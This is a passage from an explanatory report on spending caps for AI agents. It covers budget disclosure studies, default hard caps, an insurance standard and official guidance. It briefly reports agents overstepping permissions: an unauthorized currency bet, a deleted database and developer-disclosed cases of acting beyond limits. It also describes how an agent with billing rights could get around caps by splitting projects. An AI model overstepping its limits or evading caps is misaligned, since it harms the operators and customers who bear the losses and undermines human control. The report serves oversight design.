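Bouke's formula for repeated attempts gives a more general reason to allow stopping. If a task has no approved solution and nothing outside the agent ends the run, an attempt can end it only by overstepping, with chance *e*, or by a safe stop, with chance *g*. Without a cap on attempts, the chance of eventually overstepping is then *e*/(*e* + *g*). With *e* at 0.1%:

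| Chance of a safe stop per attempt | Chance of eventually overstepping |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 1% |

A cap on attempts would lower these figures. But an agent that can hand over the task can finish without using up its attempts. The handover has to end the run and pass the task to a person who will deal with it, and the operator should count it as an acceptable result. If the retailer judged its agents only by the share of refund requests they completed, anyone adjusting the agents' instructions would have a reason to discourage handovers.

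Agents will sometimes hand over work they could have finished. The retailer can check a sample of handovers and improve the instructions if many were unnecessary. An unnecessary handover takes a few minutes of staff time, but an agent overstepping its permissions usually does much more harm.

### Whether to tell the agent its budget

An agent that knows its budget could plan around it, for example by skipping a search that would use too much of it or by saving its work before the budget runs out. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens by having a small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, try to repair 136 faulty programs, with four runs per program in each of five conditions. The cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts.

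| Condition | Runs that solved the task | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Cap stated but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Cap enforced without telling the model | 53.5% | 630 |
| Cap enforced, with an unrelated sentence | 60.7% | 602 |
| Cap enforced and stated | 57.9% | 609 |

Enforcing the cap lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points and cut the tokens used per solved task about twelvefold. Models that were told the cap recovered 4.4 of those points, while models given an unrelated sentence as a placebo recovered 7.2, so the information about the budget added nothing. At a tighter cap, models told the budget did 4.2 points worse than those given the unrelated sentence, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. A running countdown of the remaining tokens didn't help either.

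The unrelated sentence wasn't perfectly neutral, because it told the model that the task was part of a batch of automated evaluations. A cap of two attempts also leaves the model little to plan. Nabi and colleagues suggest that a limit on the number of actions might be more useful to an agent, since it can count its actions but can't easily count its tokens.

Larger models may make better use of information about their remaining budget. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that shows some Claude models a running countdown so that they can pace their work and finish with a summary. Anthropic calls the budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap" and warns that a model may refuse the task, do less of it or stop early if the budget is clearly too small. It recommends first measuring usage without a budget, then setting the initial budget near the 99th percentile of that usage. *Budgets* (Avilla,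 2026) describes a separate, enforced Anthropic cap that pauses an agent's session and keeps its files and conversation.

Knowing the budget can also make an agent behave worse. In *EcoAgent-Bench*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026) gave models questions to answer with priced tools and varied the stated budget. On 115 questions that required an expensive research tool, GPT-5.4 never used the tool when the budget was too small for it, and used it only three times when the budget was about twice what was needed. On 72 questions that a cheap search could answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro used the expensive tool 1.4% of the time with budgets of 90 and 240 units, but 19.4% with a budget of 480. Nothing blocked overspending, and Gemini spent 116 units on average with a budget of 90.

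Tests of Gemini at only 90 and 240 would have missed the jump at 480. Bouke's warning about caps on attempts also applies here, because results from one disclosed budget may not hold at another. An operator should therefore test an agent at the budget it will have in use and give it the same information about that budget.

The retailer has further reasons not to tell its agents how much of the $1,000 is left. A fraudster could ask the copies how much they had left and apply to the one with the most. An agent that knew it had $300 left might also offer $300 to a customer who was owed $500. The retailer can safely tell each agent how many tokens it has left, since a fraudster could do little with that figure.

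### Using the agent's own estimate

An agent's estimate is useful, but it should never decide whether the agent may exceed a limit. Agents make forecasting errors, and they may also act beyond approved limits. According to Bouke, leading developers disclosed such cases involving their own agents between May and September 2026.

A reasonable rule is to accept the agent's estimate when it leads to less spending and to require other evidence when it would lead to more. If an agent reports that a task is impossible, the software can stop the run and pass the task to a person. If the agent forecasts that its next step will cost $2 but the step could cost $5, the software should reserve $5. A request for a larger budget should go to someone who can look at the work so far.

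Software can also watch for signs of trouble without asking the agent. Bai and colleagues found that a coding agent repeatedly viewed and edited the same files more often in its more expensive runs. Software can count those repeats, but some will be legitimate, so a high count is a better reason to alert a person than to end the run.

For the retailer, the most useful change is to the message an agent receives when the budget service refuses a refund. The message should state that a person will review the refund, that the agent's part of the task is complete, and when the customer can expect an answer. If the agent receives an error such as "payment failed", it may try again. The agent should also have a tool for handing the case to a person before any refusal, for instance when the order record doesn't match the customer's description of the purchase.

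## Assessing proposals for standard and compulsory caps

The retailer chose its own cap and built software to enforce it. Many companies will do neither, so some people want paid services to come with caps turned on by default. Insurers and regulators could also require caps. Five questions help assess these proposals: which loss the cap covers, who sets the amount, whether it blocks an action beforehand, who pays for losses above it, and how much good work it blocks.

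### Hard caps by default

The software developer Simon Willison makes the simplest proposal, in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* (2026). Any service that charges by usage would stop at a monthly limit and return errors, unless the customer has ticked a box accepting responsibility for further charges. His reason is that coding agents make it very easy to start something that costs money, and a warning email doesn't help a customer who is asleep when it arrives.

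Willison welcomes two recent features, the AWS spend limit and Google Cloud's spend caps, but neither is what he asks for because customers have to turn them on. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a setup page where the customer must choose enforcement over alerts. Google also counts usage at list price, so a customer with a 20% discount and a $1,000 cap would lose the service after spending $800.

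The lowest limit AWS lets customers set is $20 or a cautious estimate of the month's likely spending, whichever is greater, and high usage in the previous month can become the minimum. This is meant to stop ordinary variation from shutting a project down. Read literally, however, the rule could prevent a customer who had $50,000 of runaway spending in March from setting a much lower limit in April.

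Willison doesn't propose a default amount, and choosing one may be the hardest part because a new account has no history to base it on. A default of $100 a month would suit a student, such as the one who woke up to an £11,550 bill, but a growing business might reach it in a day. The business could tick the box to remove the cap, so a default that is too low seems better than one that is too high, because it protects the people least likely to look at the settings.

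Providers are already adding limits, even though they earn more when customers use more. The software company Torii counted five new spending controls from large model and cloud providers between June 18 and August 26, 2026, though it says the count depends on which controls qualify. Still, a law would now change little if it only required providers to offer a cap, but a lot if it required them to switch the cap on.

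Cloud providers also advise customers to set several limits at once. AWS's *Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends setting one budget for each pass through the agent's loop, another for each task and a third for each day, and checking all three before each call. With limits of 50 cents, $5 and $200, for example, the first would stop a single very expensive step, the second a loop of cheap steps, and the third a day of unusually heavy use. AWS rates the risk of going without such controls as high, but it only recommends them, and it sells the tools for implementing them.

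### The Agentic Risk Standard

Another proposal would compensate people for an agent's mistakes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, gives the example of someone who asks an agent to change $10,000 into Canadian dollars and loses it when the agent makes an unauthorized bet. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, propose the Agentic Risk Standard for such cases. Some of them work at companies that build payment systems for agents. They illustrate it with a $10 currency exchange:

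1. The user and the agent's provider sign an agreement that fixes the task, the deadline, a $2 fee and the test for success.
2. The user pays the fee into escrow, an account that neither side can draw on until someone has checked the result.
3. An underwriter, who plays the part of an insurer, offers to cover the $10 for a premium of 20 cents if the provider puts up $1 as collateral.
4. If both accept, the agent receives the $10. If either refuses, the user can go ahead only by signing a statement accepting the whole risk.
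5. An evaluator compares the bank's receipt with the agreement. The fee then goes to the provider or back to the user.
6. If the agent has failed in a way the policy covers, the underwriter pays the user's loss up to the policy's limit and can take the collateral toward the cost.

If the policy limit were $8, a user who lost the whole $10 would get $8 back. The standard therefore caps what the underwriter pays, and the user bears the rest. The amount the agent can lose depends on how much money it receives and whether it can borrow more.

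Hua and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation of 5,000 jobs, in which providers failed 15% of the time on average. Users bought cover when they thought it was worth the price. When the underwriter charged exactly its expected loss, users chose cover for 44.6% of jobs, and their average loss fell by 61% compared with a market without underwriting. When it charged double, they chose cover for only 12.6% of jobs and the reduction shrank to 24%.

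These reductions are overstated because the loss figures leave out the premiums users paid. The simulated underwriter also kept paying claims after its money ran out, when a real one would have stopped. In one run, it missed every sign of risk, so it priced its cover too low. Users chose cover for 82% of jobs, and the underwriter finished $67,483 in debt.

The underwriter also ended $1,412 in debt when it charged exactly its expected loss, which Hua and colleagues take as proof that it must charge more. The debt was bad luck, because the formulas give an expected profit of zero at that price. The conclusion is still right, since a company that only breaks even on average has no surplus to cover losses in a bad year.

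The larger difficulty is that pricing the cover requires a failure rate, and Hua and colleagues call this kind of risk estimate the bottleneck. No failure rate is needed if the provider puts up collateral equal to all the money at stake, because the underwriter then has nothing to lose and the paper's formula gives a premium of zero. But providers may refuse to tie up that much money. The paper's simulation assumes that only 10% would agree, although no data support that figure.

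### Insurers' conditions

An insurer could refuse to cover an agent that has no cap. Trout and colleagues recommend that reinsurers encourage insurers to treat certain safety standards as a sign of lower risk, and possibly to require them for cover. They cite Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to address the new dangers of electricity. They don't single out spending caps, but a cap would be easy to require because an inspector can test it by trying to exceed it.

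The insurer's cap might not suit the customer. An insurer with a $2 million policy limit mainly needs to keep losses below $2 million, so it might accept a cap of $500,000 a day, but the retailer would breach its loan terms if it lost $200,000 in a year. An insurer's condition can therefore establish that a cap exists and works, but the company still has to work out its own figure.

### What official texts require

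Official bodies published several texts on agents in late 2025 and 2026, but none of those discussed below sets a compulsory limit on what an agent may spend.

| Text | What it asks for | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI, May 2026 version | Companies should consider limits on agents' tools, autonomy and area of impact | No |
| NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, February 2026 | Industry-led standards, including for agents' identities and permissions | No |
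| FINRA's oversight report for 2026 | Procedures at brokers for false AI output, and scrutiny of agents that exceed their authority | A warning, not a new rule |
| FCA's payments priorities, March 2026 | Consideration of whether rules should change for agents' payments | No |
| The FCA's Mills Review, July 2026 | Standards for trusted agents | No |
| UK consultation on payment services, July 2026 | Views on changing payment law | No |

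Singapore's proposal is the most detailed. IMDA prefers limits in software to instructions in a prompt, and suggests rate limits on tools and human approval for irreversible actions such as payments. If the approver can't be reached, the software should refuse the action. IMDA doesn't specify amounts for the limits. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

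One of IMDA's case studies describes a hard cap in use at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company that uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets a ceiling on the total bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks anything above it. This works well for payroll because the company knows the right total almost exactly in advance, whereas a retailer doesn't know in advance how much it will refund on a given day. The case study gives no figures for errors blocked or payments delayed.

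The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that NIST is studying how to define agents' permissions and record their activity. The law firm Pillsbury expects that this work could later influence what buyers require of their suppliers, which could make a voluntary standard hard to avoid. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, has only issued a warning about agents, according to Lichtenberg. But the SEC's Market Access Rule already applies to brokers' orders, whatever kind of program places them.

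In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) named agents' payments as a policy question in its formal priorities for the first time but had not changed any rules, according to Payment Expert (2026). Linklaters' *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins* reports that the FCA is working on the question with the Treasury. The Mills Review, by an FCA executive director, foresees agents managing people's money within agreed limits, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance*. The payments company GoCardless, in its *AI Adoption Plan*, interprets the review as favoring standards within existing plans for sharing financial data over a new set of rules.

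The government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) aims to support payments by agents while managing the risks to consumers and businesses. Its proposals would let the FCA write more flexible rules on how customers prove their identity when they pay. It mentions that the EU has provisionally agreed on new payment laws. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* lists the Treasury's response as due in the last quarter of 2026. Britain's competition authority has confirmed that existing consumer law applies to purchases made through agents.

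### A duty like the one on brokers

Regulators could extend the brokers' duty to payment companies. A payment company would have to agree on a limit with every customer whose agents can move money, and refuse any payment that would exceed it. The customer would choose the amount, much as the SEC lets brokers choose their own thresholds. The retailer's payment company might then refuse refunds above $20,000 a day, even if the retailer's own budget service had failed.

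The UK consultation describes a change that already lets payment companies delay certain transfers by up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has tricked the customer into paying. A regulator could allow a similar delay for payments above an agent's limit, to give the customer time to approve them.

Compulsion is easiest to justify when an agent can lose other people's money. If the retailer overspends on refunds, its owners and lender bear the loss, and the lender has already protected itself through the loan terms. It isn't obvious why the law should choose a safer policy for them. But a company whose agents invest its customers' savings could gain from loose limits while the customers took most of the losses.

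### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Loss it limits | Who sets the amount | Does it block beforehand? | Who pays the excess | Good work it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default caps | The bill for one service | The provider, until the customer changes it | Usually only after spending reaches the cap | Usually the customer | All new use of the service until the cap resets |
| Layered budgets | Model and tool costs | The operator | Yes | The operator | Calls that would exceed any of the budgets |
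| Agentic Risk Standard | The user's loss on a covered job | The user, provider and underwriter | Only until the agent receives the money | The user | Jobs for which nobody accepts the terms or the risk |
| Insurer's condition | Depends on the cap required | The insurer sets a maximum | Depends on the cap required | The customer, above the policy's limit | Depends on the cap required |
| Singapore's framework | Any harm the operator chooses to limit | The operator | Yes, if the operator follows the advice | The operator, or whoever is harmed | Actions waiting for approval |
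| Duty on payment companies | Payments by the customer's agents | The customer | Yes | The payment company, if its block fails | Proper payments above the limit |

Default caps and layered budgets would have limited the accounting agent's $50,000 bill but would do nothing about wrongful refunds. Only a payment duty would force a cap on the retailer's refunds, though an insurer could require a cap as a condition of cover. The Agentic Risk Standard could help if the retailer hired its agents from another company and that company put up collateral, but not if the retailer ran the agents itself.

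Figures for refused work are scarce. In another of IMDA's case studies, the software company Dayos lets an agent handle 60% of its internal IT requests on its own. An engineer must approve the agent's solution for another 30%, and the agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. So the limits keep a person involved in 40% of requests, but the case study doesn't show how many of those the agent would have handled correctly.

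### Objections to caps

A cap can take down a working service. AWS calls reaching a spend limit "a disruptive experience" and recommends spend limits mainly for experiments. On Google Cloud, a service can take up to an hour to recover after someone lifts the cap. Willison replies that most businesses and individuals would prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000. That is plausible for a single incident. A shop that loses $300 an hour in sales while its website is down would lose $3,000 in ten hours, whereas the accounting agent spent that much in under four minutes. But a cap may interrupt legitimate traffic many times for each runaway it stops. Neither Willison nor the two providers offer figures on this, so a business whose customers depend on its website has a fair reason to opt out, provided it has some other limit.

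Caps may also make people feel safe from harms that have nothing to do with spending. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database would have stayed within all of the financial limits above. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that privacy breaches, defamation and psychological harm have no agreed price, so their standard can't yet cover them. The remedy is to restrict permissions as well, as IMDA advises. Whether caps make operators careless is unknown. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in another said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys differed in their questions and respondents, but the gap suggests that insurers may be too easily reassured.

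The burden on small firms depends on who has to build the cap. If a budget service costs $20,000 to build, the retailer spends $1,000 for each of its 20 agents, while a shop with one agent spends the full $20,000 on it. A default cap costs the shop nothing to build, and a duty on payment companies would spread the expense over many customers. Small firms can still be left without a cap, since some providers limit who can use theirs. Google's, for instance, aren't available to customers who buy through a reseller.

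People can get around a cap by splitting their spending, sometimes without meaning to. On Google Cloud, a company that caps each of two services at $1,000 a month in each of ten projects could still spend $20,000 a month. If someone moves a project to a different billing account, Google deletes the project's caps, and any service they had paused restarts. An agent with permission to create projects or change billing could get around a cap in the same ways. A default cap should therefore cover the whole account, and the agent's login should not have permission to change billing.

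The most serious objection may be that people raise a cap as soon as it stops them. On AWS, a project's owner can raise the limit at any time, and restarts a paused project by doing so. On Google Cloud, lifting a cap switches it off for the rest of the month unless the customer also raises the amount. A customer who lifts a cap on the 3rd of the month to end an outage could leave a faulty agent without a limit for four weeks.

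A raised cap can still be useful. An owner who raises a cap from $1,000 to $2,000 has at least learned about the problem and limited the next loss. Providers could make a limited increase the easy choice by replacing the button that removes a cap with one that raises it by a fixed amount for a day. For compulsory caps, a regulator could require a second person to approve each increase and the company to record the reason. Nobody outside the providers knows how often customers raise their caps, or how often a runaway is the cause. AWS and Google could publish those totals without naming customers.
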